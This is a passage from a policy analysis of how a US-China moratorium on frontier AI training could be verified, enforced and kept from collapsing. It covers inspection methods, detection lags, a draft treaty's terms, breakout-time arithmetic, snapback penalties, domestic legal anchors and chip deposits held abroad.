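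Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, judge that governments cannot verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. One plan for doing this would require special monitoring hardware in data centers and a separate data center that all sides trusted. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work.

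The two studies differ mainly over secrecy. Scher and Thiergart would let inspectors see a great deal, while Harack and colleagues look for methods that protect each side's secrets. Governments could therefore have intrusive verification soon, or more discreet verification several years later.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer-reviewed, considers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. It proposes six layers of verification, each of which could eventually work without the others. Three depend on hardware: security features inside the chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

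Security features inside the chips could provide the most precise evidence, but governments might have to replace chips that were not secure enough. Engineers could add taps and sensors to existing chips, although the strongest taps would need new hardware. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around all three hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress, but do not say how long that would take. Governments could start using the other three layers with little preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain because employees may keep quiet or lie well.

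Using several detection methods should catch more violations than using one. If three methods each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation and worked independently, there would be an 87.5 percent chance that at least one would catch it. But one act of evasion could defeat several methods at once. A site unknown to inspectors, for example, has no taps, sensors or approved chips, so only chip records and methods that rely on people could expose it.

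Agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it looks. Aaron Scher also worked on the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford and RAND reports. None of the three studies tested a complete system against a government that was trying to cheat.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Choussat and Khoja argue that governments need not wait for better hardware. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would each work inside the other country's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. They could also question employees, inspect the hardware and use AI systems to search the records for violations.

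The argument that inspecting well-known AI companies requires no new technology is convincing. Most AI companies already keep detailed records for their own purposes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, as Scher notes. Inspectors could also judge things that a power meter cannot measure, such as whether a company is letting AI systems do research on their own.

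The proposal is weaker against a government that moves the work elsewhere. A secret state project would not keep its records on a company's usual systems, so Choussat and Khoja rely on chip sales, satellite images and electricity data to detect it. These same methods leave about a million chips unaccounted for and might miss a disguised site.

Choussat and Khoja also claim that whole-lab inspection would expose few additional secrets, because other states can already steal most of what matters. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company chat systems, and foreign governments can bribe them or hack their computers. There is some truth in this. Anthropic's view that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" fits the idea that American methods leak quickly, though the work of China's own researchers could also explain the small gap.

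An inspector would have legal access to a company's code and messages every day, whereas a spy usually gets fragments, often late and at some risk. The inspector might also learn about the company's security weaknesses or its work for the armed forces. Inspectors might not need copies of the finished models, and withholding these would limit the damage. Even so, the leading country would give away more than it learned, which conflicts with Amodei's condition that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States.

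While a pause lasts, neither side can use the other's training methods to build a forbidden model. If the pause collapses, both can use them immediately, and the side that was behind gains more. Whole-lab inspection would therefore make secret cheating harder but could shorten China's breakout time after an open exit. The claim that little secrecy would be lost is too optimistic, although a government afraid enough of AI might accept the loss.

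### When inspection costs more than the deal is worth

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) argues that many arms-control agreements have been prevented because a deal needs enough transparency to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it threatens either side's security. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the two sides keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. An online appendix shows that the main results still hold when both sides can arm.

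After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to accept United Nations weapons inspectors, and American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. When American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998, those services were among the targets. A government with no forbidden weapons might still have reason to refuse inspectors who could help an enemy choose targets.

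The conflict between catching violations and protecting secrets rules out a deal when a side would lose more from inspection than it gains from the pause. In an example with invented numbers, a pause is worth 2 more than a race to each side, and the inspected side loses 0.3 in exposed secrets for every 10 percent of violations inspectors can catch. If inspectors need to catch 60 percent of violations to deter cheating, the loss is 1.8 and both sides still benefit from the pause. If they need to catch 86 percent, the earlier estimate for a government with little to fear from its own voters and courts, the loss is about 2.6 and the deal fails. If better methods cut the loss to 0.1 for every 10 percent, the loss from even the stricter inspection is less than 0.9, and a deal is possible again.

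Technology could let inspectors check compliance while exposing fewer secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a shared data center where a company could submit encrypted records, an agreed program could check them, and inspectors would receive only the result. Some cryptographic methods can prove a claim without revealing anything else, but Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse say they are still too expensive for most AI uses. Both governments would also have to be sure that nobody had hidden a way to extract data from the hardware.

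Similarly, an international staff of neutral inspectors could see sensitive records and report only whether a country was complying, so neither government would see the other's secrets directly. But the inspectors could still be spies or make mistakes, as the Iraqi case suggests. Inspectors from a third country might also lack the expertise to recognize forbidden research, since most leading specialists work for American or Chinese companies.

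In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that better tools for analyzing data help spies as well as inspectors. Even a narrow record of computing use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilize its chips. A government that fears this may restrict the data, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads the other side to demand more access. Daley therefore wants the inspected country to be able to check what inspectors collected and kept, but accepts that some information will leak.

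A large AI data center is as easy to see as a missile silo, but it can serve both permitted and forbidden purposes. Biotechnology poses the same problem because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, as Daley explains, drawing on Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023).

Politicians also have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgments rather than scientists' recommendations. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Opponents of an AI moratorium could similarly demand more certainty than any inspectors could provide.

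In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman argues that the uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can help adversaries reach arms-control agreements, according to New Books Network's summary. If she is right, a change of government could make a moratorium easier to reach, though it could also threaten one.

### What is hardest to see

Algorithmic research may be the hardest activity to monitor, because a better training method can begin as a small experiment. According to a study Scher cites, developers made about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

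Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test its best ideas. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. He calls this guess speculative, and it would be less useful if AI systems took over the research, because they are easy to copy and harder to find than human experts.

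Even slow progress in algorithms would weaken a compute cap over time. If the compute needed for a dangerous model halved every year, the cap would have to fall by 90% in a little over three years, and inspectors would have to find hidden clusters a tenth as large. Inspection methods that work when an agreement begins could fail before it ends, even if nobody breaks a rule.

Spreading chips across many small buildings would make each one less conspicuous, but more people would have to keep the secret. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an operation with tens of thousands of sites, each needing visits from technicians. MIRI argues that such a project could not keep every site hidden from intelligence agencies or guarantee that nobody would report it. That seems plausible for tens of thousands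 of sites, but a few dozen medium-sized ones would need far fewer people and might still be too small for satellites to identify.

Military projects would be hard to verify because governments would refuse inspectors much of the access they need. Harack and colleagues consider rules on AI weapons barely verifiable today and expect five years of work to improve this only slightly. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions is a rule of this kind. A cap on training would be easier to check, since a power meter outside a military data center would give away much less about it than an inspection of its software. But if governments exempted military sites altogether, a site with 50,000 chips could exceed a cap of 10^25 FLOP in about six days.

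### How soon a violation would come to light

The table shows roughly how long it would take to detect the main kinds of secret violation. Except for the first, these times are judgments based on the evidence above, and no one has measured them.

| Violation | Likely detection lag | Main weakness of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden training at a declared data center with outside power meters | About a day | Based on simulated data |
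| Forbidden research inside a company under whole-lab inspection | Days to weeks | Nobody has tried this |
| Removing chips from a declared site | Days with cameras, otherwise until a later visit | Depends on access and sample size |
| A new site of more than 10 megawatts, without disguise | Months | Based on one study of satellite images |
| A disguised site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips | Months to years | Depends on informants and intelligence |
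| Small experiments with algorithms | No reliable limit | No known method finds them all |

Inspectors could probably detect a violation at a declared site much sooner than four to nine quarters, the lag that a pause could survive in most of the earlier examples. Nobody can promise the same for a disguised site, and governments could spend further months arguing over whether the evidence proved a violation. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could reach a cap of 10^25 FLOP in a month, probably long before anyone found it.

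Inspections cannot prevent a country from openly leaving the moratorium. The inspectors' last count would help the other side estimate the departing country's breakout time, but it would not lengthen that time.

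## Treaty terms and domestic laws that slow a withdrawal

A treaty's terms can make leaving a moratorium slower and less rewarding, though they cannot force the United States or China to stay. The most detailed proposal for such a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025 and later revised. It contains a complete draft treaty with a commentary on each article.

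### What the draft would require

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the cap.

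Governments would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and move it to a declared site. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24, so a small owner could evade the approval rule but would struggle to break the ban. Companies could keep running their existing models.

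An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its only initial members, would set policy and adopt the budget, and it could act only if both agreed. A technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work, and either government could veto its decisions. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the proposal, Scher (2025) described an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Two governments might more readily accept a council they control than an independent agency, but the council also gives each new president more ways to obstruct the agreement.

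### What a new president could undo alone

A new president could not loosen the limits alone, because amendments need the consent of both council members. Any new negotiation would start from the existing text. In *Re-election and Renegotiation*, Buisseret and Bernhardt model such bargaining when one government may lose office, and find that the prospect of an election can help or wreck an agreement. A president who wanted easier terms could still threaten to leave, which would be a strong bargaining tool.

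The president could also undermine the agreement without leaving it. The American council member could refuse to pass a budget or appoint a new Director-General. In an emergency, the Director-General could lower the FLOP limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. If Washington let every such change lapse, the old limits would gradually become too high as algorithms improved.

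The draft's worst flaw is its rule on challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The whole council would have to approve a visit, so a government accused of cheating could veto the inspection of its own site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Copying that rule would not work in a council of two, since the accused government would hold half the votes. Negotiators could instead give each side a fixed number of inspections a year that the other could not block.

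### Leaving under the draft

The agreement would have no end date, though its members would meet every three years to review it. As in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a member could leave if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests, but it would have to give 12 months' notice instead of that treaty's six. During that year it would have to surrender or destroy its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

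By the Korea Times' figures, an American president who obeyed this clause would give up about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. No president who wanted to leave in order to race would do that, so the clause would mainly turn a lawful exit into a breach. The breach would make it easier for China and other members to justify penalties and would give the president's opponents at home a better legal case, but the chips would still be on American soil.

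The draft allows "protective actions" against a country that kept them, starting with sanctions and possibly escalating to cyberattacks or military strikes on data centers. Members would promise not to treat such a strike as aggression. Neither nuclear power seems likely to keep that promise or to rely on the other to keep it. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to exit are difficult in practice, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on building bombs despite sanctions.

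### States outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last perhaps six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause that bound only the United States and China might last a couple of years before another developer caught up. A third country close to the frontier would give Washington or Beijing a respectable reason to leave, so how a treaty deals with outsiders affects how long its members stay.

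The draft would generally deny outsiders AI chips and the machines that make them. An outside company could still rent chips in a member country, where inspectors would monitor their use. In an essay on countries that refuse to join, the MIRI Technical Governance Team adds inducements, including access to members' computing power and help with the cost of monitoring. Members could also ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out. The outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. Members would also forbid their citizens to help with banned research abroad.

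An embargo seems workable as long as the United States, China and their partners control the chip supply. It would be least effective against a country that had already stockpiled chips, which is why the MIRI Technical Governance Team considers it vital that such countries join. The embargo also needs the cooperation of Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips and which Beijing claims as its territory. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

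A country could join the treaty, build chip factories with imported equipment and then leave. To guard against this, the draft would also require both Washington and Beijing to approve sales of that equipment between members.

### Breakout time and the value of notice

Suppose that a departing country wants a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. It has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them working at 40 percent of that speed. Together they perform

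100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second.

The run takes 5 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days. With a million chips, only about 5 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, it takes about 14.5 days.

This calculation covers one successful training run. A real project would also need experiments, training data, post-training and a fast network between the chips, so its breakout time would be longer. But a country could do some of that preparation before it left the treaty, without breaking a rule on training runs.

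A notice period protects the other side only if it can respond in time. Let *N* be the notice period, *B* the breakout time and *R* the time the other side needs for an effective response. The response comes in time if

*N* + *B* > *R*.

With a year's notice and a million chips, the other side has about 380 days. That is enough time to negotiate or impose tariffs, but not to build an advanced chip factory, which takes several years. If the departing country ignores the notice period, *N* is zero and the other side has only 14.5 days.

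Notice also does little to correct an imbalance in chips. Suppose the United States left the agreement with a million chips and China had 200,000. If both started training on the day the agreement ended, the American run would finish in 14.5 days and the Chinese run in 72. A year's notice would narrow this gap only if China could get more chips during that year, and the United States restricts China's access to the best ones.

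Breakout time can also shrink during a pause. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling threefold each year. A research ban might slow this decline but probably would not stop it. The table starts from the 100,000 chips in the example and shows what happens if the stock doubles every year, with and without the historical rate of algorithmic progress.

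| Years into the pause | Chip stock fixed, no progress in algorithms | Chip stock doubles each year | Chip stock doubles and algorithms improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 days | 145 days | 145 days |
| 1 | 145 days | 72 days | 24 days |
| 2 | 145 days | 36 days | 4 days |
| 3 | 145 days | 18 days | 16 hours |

If companies kept adding chips to run permitted models, the warning time under an agreement could shrink from months to hours, even if nobody cheated. The gain from leaving, *X* in the exit formula, would grow each year. Each government would also lose more by waiting, so it could tolerate less political risk in the other country. A limit on chip stocks would slow this, and the draft lets the council cap annual chip production for that reason.

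A cap on new chips leaves the existing stock in place. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down both the chip supply chain and existing chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because it would deprive people of useful AI services and because they think governments can verify how chips are used. Verification addresses the risk of secret cheating better than the risk that a country openly withdraws.

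### A fixed term or no end date

In her book *The Continent of International Law*, Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of international agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that the typical agreement has an end date and a withdrawal clause. More than 80 percent of the economic agreements had an end date, as did just over half of the environmental ones.

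Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, explains end dates as insurance. Governments cannot predict how an agreement will work out, and some will refuse to sign if they might be trapped in a bad one. She found that they use fixed terms more often when uncertainty is high and when they are more averse to risk, and less often when fixed terms are more burdensome. In her reply to Nyarko, she argued that the parties can keep a fixed-term agreement until it expires and then adjust it. Few subjects of negotiation are as uncertain as AI, so her theory favors a short, renewable pause.

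The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Some governments might never have joined if it had been permanent from the start.

There are problems with applying this to a moratorium. Koremenos' evidence shows that governments choose end dates sensibly, but not that an end date makes an agreement last. The selection problem in Nyarko's comparison also applies here.

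A fixed-term agreement also ends if nobody acts to renew it. New START would have expired in February 2021, but Joe Biden extended it two days before the deadline, two weeks after taking office. When the extension ended five years later, no agreement replaced it. A two-year pause would need five renewals to last twelve years. If each renewal had a 90 percent chance of success, the pause would have a 59 percent chance of lasting that long. At 80 percent per renewal, the chance would fall to 33 percent.

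Finally, a known end date gives both sides a reason to cheat as it approaches. In the earlier example, the longest tolerable detection lag was nine quarters. A two-year pause lasts only eight quarters, so a violation that took nine to discover would come to light after the pause had expired. Only the hope of renewal would deter cheating. Both sides might also stockpile chips before the deadline, which would shorten breakout time just as they had to decide whether to renew.

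Whether an agreement has a fixed term or is open-ended may matter less than it seems. *Contracting on Time* (2005), an economics paper about buyers and sellers, shows that constantly renegotiated short contracts and a permanent contract with a notice period can both encourage efficient investment. The result comes from trade, where the end of a contract does not usually leave one side in danger. A permanent moratorium with a notice period shorter than *R* would give less protection than the word "permanent" suggests.

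Existing institutions also influence how long an agreement is set to last, according to *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements*. Washington and Beijing already renew their trade truce for short periods and hold their AI dialogue within the same talks, so a first pause would probably have a short term too. If so, it should expire well into an American presidential term, after a new administration has had time to study the evidence but before it starts campaigning. A sensible compromise would be a pause of two or three years that continued automatically unless one side gave a year's notice.

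### Small steps or one large bargain

Pausing in small steps reduces what either side can gain by breaking the deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a complete pause is worth 10 to each side, but a side that breaks it gets 16. If both sides pause completely at once, each is tempted to break the deal. Suppose instead that they pause in ten steps worth 1 each, and that breaking any step yields 1.6 and ends the cooperation. A side that breaks the first step gets 1.6 but gives up a possible 10, so it has good reason to continue.

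At the last step, breaking the deal again yields more than keeping it (1.6 versus 1). If both sides know which step is last, each expects the other to cheat there. Each then has less reason to comply at the step before, and so on back to the first. Steps therefore work best when neither side knows which one will be the last.

Scher and colleagues sketch a path to binding limits that starts with joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. The two governments would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most dangerous systems and warn each other before very large training runs. They would agree to binding limits only after testing the inspection methods.

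The United States and China already have a declaration on nuclear weapons and a channel for AI incidents, so advance notice of large training runs would be a natural next step. Giving notice would be a small burden, and each side could compare the other's notices with satellite images and other intelligence.

An AI moratorium is hard to divide into equal steps, though, because limiting half of a country's chips may give no protection if the other half can train the forbidden model. While negotiators worked on the early steps, chips and knowledge would keep spreading, and governments would have more time to hide chips. Each step would also need a new decision, perhaps from a president who opposed the previous one. Small steps seem right for reporting and inspection, but the limits on computing power would have to take effect together.

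### Snapback and automatic penalties

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal contained the best-known attempt to make a penalty automatic. Under the deal, the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran. Russia or China could normally have vetoed any attempt to restore them, so the negotiators arranged for the council to vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. A veto would then bring the sanctions back.

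If a country in the deal thought Iran was violating it, the country first took the complaint to a joint commission of the parties. If that failed, it could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". The council then had to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and the old sanctions returned 30 days after the notice unless the resolution passed. Any permanent member could veto the resolution, so Russia and China could not protect Iran by themselves. The power to start this process expired on October 18, 2025.

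Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on August 28, 2025, seven weeks before their power to do so expired. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On September 19, the Security Council rejected a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, with four votes in favor, nine against and two abstentions. A week later, it rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the night of September 27.

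Snapback worked legally as its designers intended, because Russia and China, both permanent members of the Security Council, opposed the penalty and could not stop it. Its practical effect was more limited. Iran had begun to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, so the penalty came six years late. Triggering snapback was a political decision, and the Europeans delayed it in the hope of saving the deal. Russia and China then refused to recognize the sanctions, and in November Iran ended an arrangement it had made with the inspectors in September.

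The snapback mechanism also gave Iran no comparable penalty to use when the United States left the deal in 2018. In August 2020 the Trump administration tried to trigger snapback, and 13 of the council's 15 members objected, mostly because the United States was no longer in the deal. A country that leaves may therefore lose its right to use the penalties, but losing that right did not bring the United States back.

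A moratorium could not rely on the Security Council in the same way, because there are no suspended UN sanctions on the United States or China to bring back. The two governments could instead agree on trade penalties in advance and suspend them for six months at a time. The penalties would return automatically unless each government certified that the other was complying, which would avoid a long delay like the one over Iran.

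But under this design, a president who wanted to wreck the agreement could refuse to certify, much as Trump ended the American side of the Iran deal by not renewing the sanctions waivers. To avoid this, the treaty would need to bring back the penalties if nobody acts but keep the limits on training in force. The defaults should differ because restoring penalties by mistake would hurt trade for a few months, while letting the limits lapse by mistake might allow someone to train a dangerous model.

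### Anchors in American law

Congress could keep the limits in force by writing them into a statute. Scher and colleagues cite two precedents, a 1998 law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies and changes in the Clean Air Act that carried out the Montreal Protocol. A law that stated the limit itself would remain in force after the president withdrew from the agreement, but one that banned training "as required by the agreement" might lapse.

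Such a law would be difficult to repeal. Under the Senate's current rules, 41 of its 100 members can block most bills. Approving a treaty takes 67 votes if every member votes, so a moratorium that began with that much support could lose 26 supporters and still have enough to block repeal. But a simple majority of the Senate could change the rule that lets 41 members block a bill.

A president can also decline to enforce a law. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it and kept extending the delay until a sale closed a year later. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores for fear of penalties, but restored it less than four weeks later, after the attorney general assured them they would not face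 any. An AI company with a similar assurance could do a lot of training in a year.

Congress could also try to restrict withdrawal itself, as it did for NATO. A provision in the December 2023 defense law forbids a president to withdraw the United States from the alliance without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and bars the use of federal money to support a withdrawal. Marco Rubio, who later became Trump's secretary of state, co-sponsored the provision.

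No court has decided whether the NATO law is constitutional. Its defenders can cite Justice Jackson's view that a president's power is weakest when he defies Congress, while the Justice Department could repeat its objection to the Open Skies law. The ban on spending may do little to prevent a withdrawal, since giving notice takes only a letter. A challenger would also need standing to sue, which courts have often denied to individual members of Congress.

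A similar law for a moratorium would still be worth passing, although it should not convince Beijing that an American withdrawal was impossible. A president who ignored the law would at least have to break it in public, and the legal uncertainty might make companies and banks reluctant to invest in forbidden data centers until a court had ruled.

Congress might give enforcement to an independent agency, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members serve staggered terms so that a new president inherits officials chosen by predecessors and cannot replace them all at once. This protection has become less reliable. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of two labor boards while their lawsuits continued, and that June he dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An agency could still make a quiet reversal harder by publishing its findings, but Congress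 could not count on it to resist a determined president.

Companies with a stake in the agreement might defend it longer. American chemical companies came to accept limits on the gases that damaged the ozone layer partly because they expected to sell the replacements. Scher notes that the AI industry is much larger, comparing the old market for those gases, about $10 billion, with Nvidia's value of $4 trillion in August 2025. Comparing the size of a market with the value of a company's shares exaggerates the difference, but AI companies clearly have more money to spend on resisting limits.

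A company that earned its income from existing models would benefit from a pause because it would no longer have to spend billions on the next one, and it would want the law to bind its competitors too. The companies closest to a breakthrough would have the opposite interest, and they would own many of the chips.

Local benefits may not be enough to save a policy either. The climate law Biden signed in 2022 brought a lot of investment to Republican districts, yet Republicans in Congress cut many of its subsidies in July 2025. A moratorium would need supporters with as direct an interest as the companies that had claims under the Algiers Accords, but the benefit of avoiding a disaster is spread thinly over everyone.

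### What could bind Beijing

China has a clearer formal rule than the United States for ending treaties. Its constitution lets the Standing Committee of the national legislature decide whether to ratify or abrogate them. But the Communist Party controls that committee, so a Chinese leader who wanted to leave would face less resistance than an American president who had to persuade Congress.

A Chinese law with numerical limits would still be useful, because ministries, local officials and companies would know what the leadership expected of them. Xi could also attach his own name to the pause or have a party congress endorse it. Ignoring the limits would then be risky for officials, and a reversal would embarrass him. But he could still order one, and a successor would be less embarrassed by it.

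China's membership of the World Trade Organization suggests a more practical approach. To join in 2001, China revised more than 2,000 laws and regulations, and its exporters came to depend on access to foreign markets. It has broken or evaded some of the rules, as its trading partners often complain, but it has not left. A moratorium could similarly give Chinese companies something valuable in installments, such as computing power for permitted uses, which would stop if China withdrew. This would work only while China could not make enough good chips of its own.

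Beijing may resist strict exit terms. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a government which expects to grow stronger gives up future opportunities when it accepts terms that make it hard to leave. If Chinese leaders expect to catch up in chips, they will probably want a short agreement that is easy to leave. For now, though, an American exit would hurt China more than a Chinese exit would hurt the United States, so Beijing also has a reason to want strict terms. Its choice would give Washington some evidence of how Chinese leaders expected the race to go.

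## Ways to make a breach costly or impossible

Treaty clauses and statutes restrain a government only if its officials are willing to obey them. Negotiators could also arrange for a government to lose something valuable if it breaks the moratorium, or for its chips to be incapable of the forbidden work. Political scientists have mostly studied such losses as signals, because a state that accepts a loss may be showing that it means what it says.

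### Four kinds of cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts these costs by when a state incurs them and whether they depend on what it does later. James Fearon described sunk costs and tying hands in 1997, and Quek added installment costs and reducible costs. The AI examples in the table are illustrative.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example for an AI moratorium |
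|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Washington spends $2 billion on an inspection center |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Washington commits itself to paying inspectors for ten years, whether or not it stays |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | The president promises in public to keep the pause and would lose support by breaking it |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes | Washington hands over a deposit and gets it back if it keeps the pause |

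Real signals often mix these costs. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Installment costs can create their own commitment problem, because a government that leaves a moratorium might stop paying the inspectors.

Quek tested the four costs on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They read about an unnamed country that threatened war over territory and rated how likely it was to carry out the threat. The cost of making the threat was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. All four kinds of cost made the threat more believable at 10, but only the reducible cost did at 2.

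This suggests that even a modest refundable deposit could impress a foreign audience. But a threat to fight differs from a promise to hold back, and the experiment's participants did not have to consider how much a government might gain by breaking its word.

### Why the penalty has to match the gain

That gain is central to the model by Patell and Guest, who study restraint in using a decisive advantage rather than a pause in building one. In their model, the rival may attack first because it cannot tell whether the United States is restrained or aggressive.

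Suppose that each side would lose 10 in a war, and that an aggressive United States would gain 50 by exploiting its advantage later. A restrained government would accept a loss of up to 10 to reassure its rival and avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept a loss of up to 60, because peace lets it avoid losing 10 now and gain 50 later. An aggressive government would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would, so the rival can't use sunk costs to tell them apart. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

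A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its promise can deter even an aggressive government if it is large enough. With a penalty of 40, an aggressive government that exploits its advantage still comes out 10 ahead. With a penalty of 50 or more, it does at least as well by holding back. Both types of government will then make the promise and keep it, so the rival doesn't need to know which type it faces. A refundable deposit must also be at least 50 to have this effect.

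In this model, keeping the promise is worth zero. But keeping a moratorium has some value, so the penalty only has to cover the difference in value between leaving and staying, which was 6 in the first example of open exit.

The result on sunk costs also applies to a pause. A government that plans to cheat has more to gain from its rival's restraint than an honest government does, so it would gladly help pay for an inspection center. The center would be useful for catching violations, but a government's willingness to fund it would be poor evidence of sincerity. Even proof of the present government's sincerity would reveal little about the next one.

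### Chips held abroad as a deposit

In an escrow, an independent party holds an asset until others have met their obligations. The Algiers Accords of 1981 used one between two hostile governments. The United States transferred nearly $8 billion of Iran's frozen assets to an account that Algeria's central bank held in London, and the bank released the money once Algeria certified that the American hostages had left Iran. Iran also promised to keep at least $500 million in a separate account to pay American claims, but from 1992 it let the balance fall below that level.

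For AI, Patell and Guest suggest using computing power as the deposit. The United States would put a large number of chips in a country it had little control over. American companies could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Harack and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which rival states jointly monitor data centers on neutral territory and move more chips there over time, matching each other's contributions.

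The deposit would have to be very large. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 500,000 chips would be worth $15 billion. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, an article in Tom's Hardware, reports the four companies' planned capital spending, some of which is not for AI. The deposit would equal only about 2 percent of that $725 billion. The federal government, which spends about $7 trillion a year, could easily compensate the companies that owned the chips.

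Losing 500,000 chips would also do little to slow the United States. If American companies own three-quarters of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, in line with the Korea Times' figure for computing power, the deposit would be about 3 percent of their stock. Even if they placed 80 percent of their chips abroad, they would keep about 3 million at home, enough to finish the forbidden training run in the earlier breakout example in under five days. Losing the chips abroad, worth about $360 billion, would be a serious penalty, but a president who broke the moratorium might expect to gain far more from winning the race.

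The value of a deposit also changes over time. Because AI could make today's fortunes look trivial, Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts. Chips lose value as they become obsolete. If they lost 30 percent of their value each year, a $15 billion deposit would be worth about $5 billion after three years. The agreement would have to require regular additions, which a new president could refuse to make, as Iran did.

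#### When the owner gets it back

A government that knows when its deposit will be returned can wait until then and break its promise. Patell and Guest argue that remote access largely solves this problem, because companies can keep using the deposited chips without ever bringing them home.

A deposit could also discourage cheating near the end of a fixed-term pause, because the country that made it could still lose it on the last day. If inspectors might need nine quarters to discover a violation, the host could hold the chips for that long after the pause ended.

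#### Whether the host would act

The owner might try to take the deposited chips back by force. Patell and Guest's partial answer is that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed a breach, so the United States would have to act against the host at the same moment it broke its promise. Harack and colleagues would give each side the right to wipe or destroy the equipment that stores sensitive data. They also suggest using several host countries, so that no single host could demand favors by threatening to shut a site down. Construction could begin immediately, but they know of no robust public solution to some of the security problems.

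The United States is more likely to pressure the host than to raid it. A small country that seized billions of dollars' worth of American property would expect sanctions, so its government might decide that the evidence of a breach was unclear. Washington would not choose a host friendly to China, which might act too quickly. The two governments could agree in advance that the host must disconnect the chips if either of them gives notice of withdrawal. The host would then have little to judge if one of them withdrew openly, but it would still have to weigh the evidence of secret cheating.

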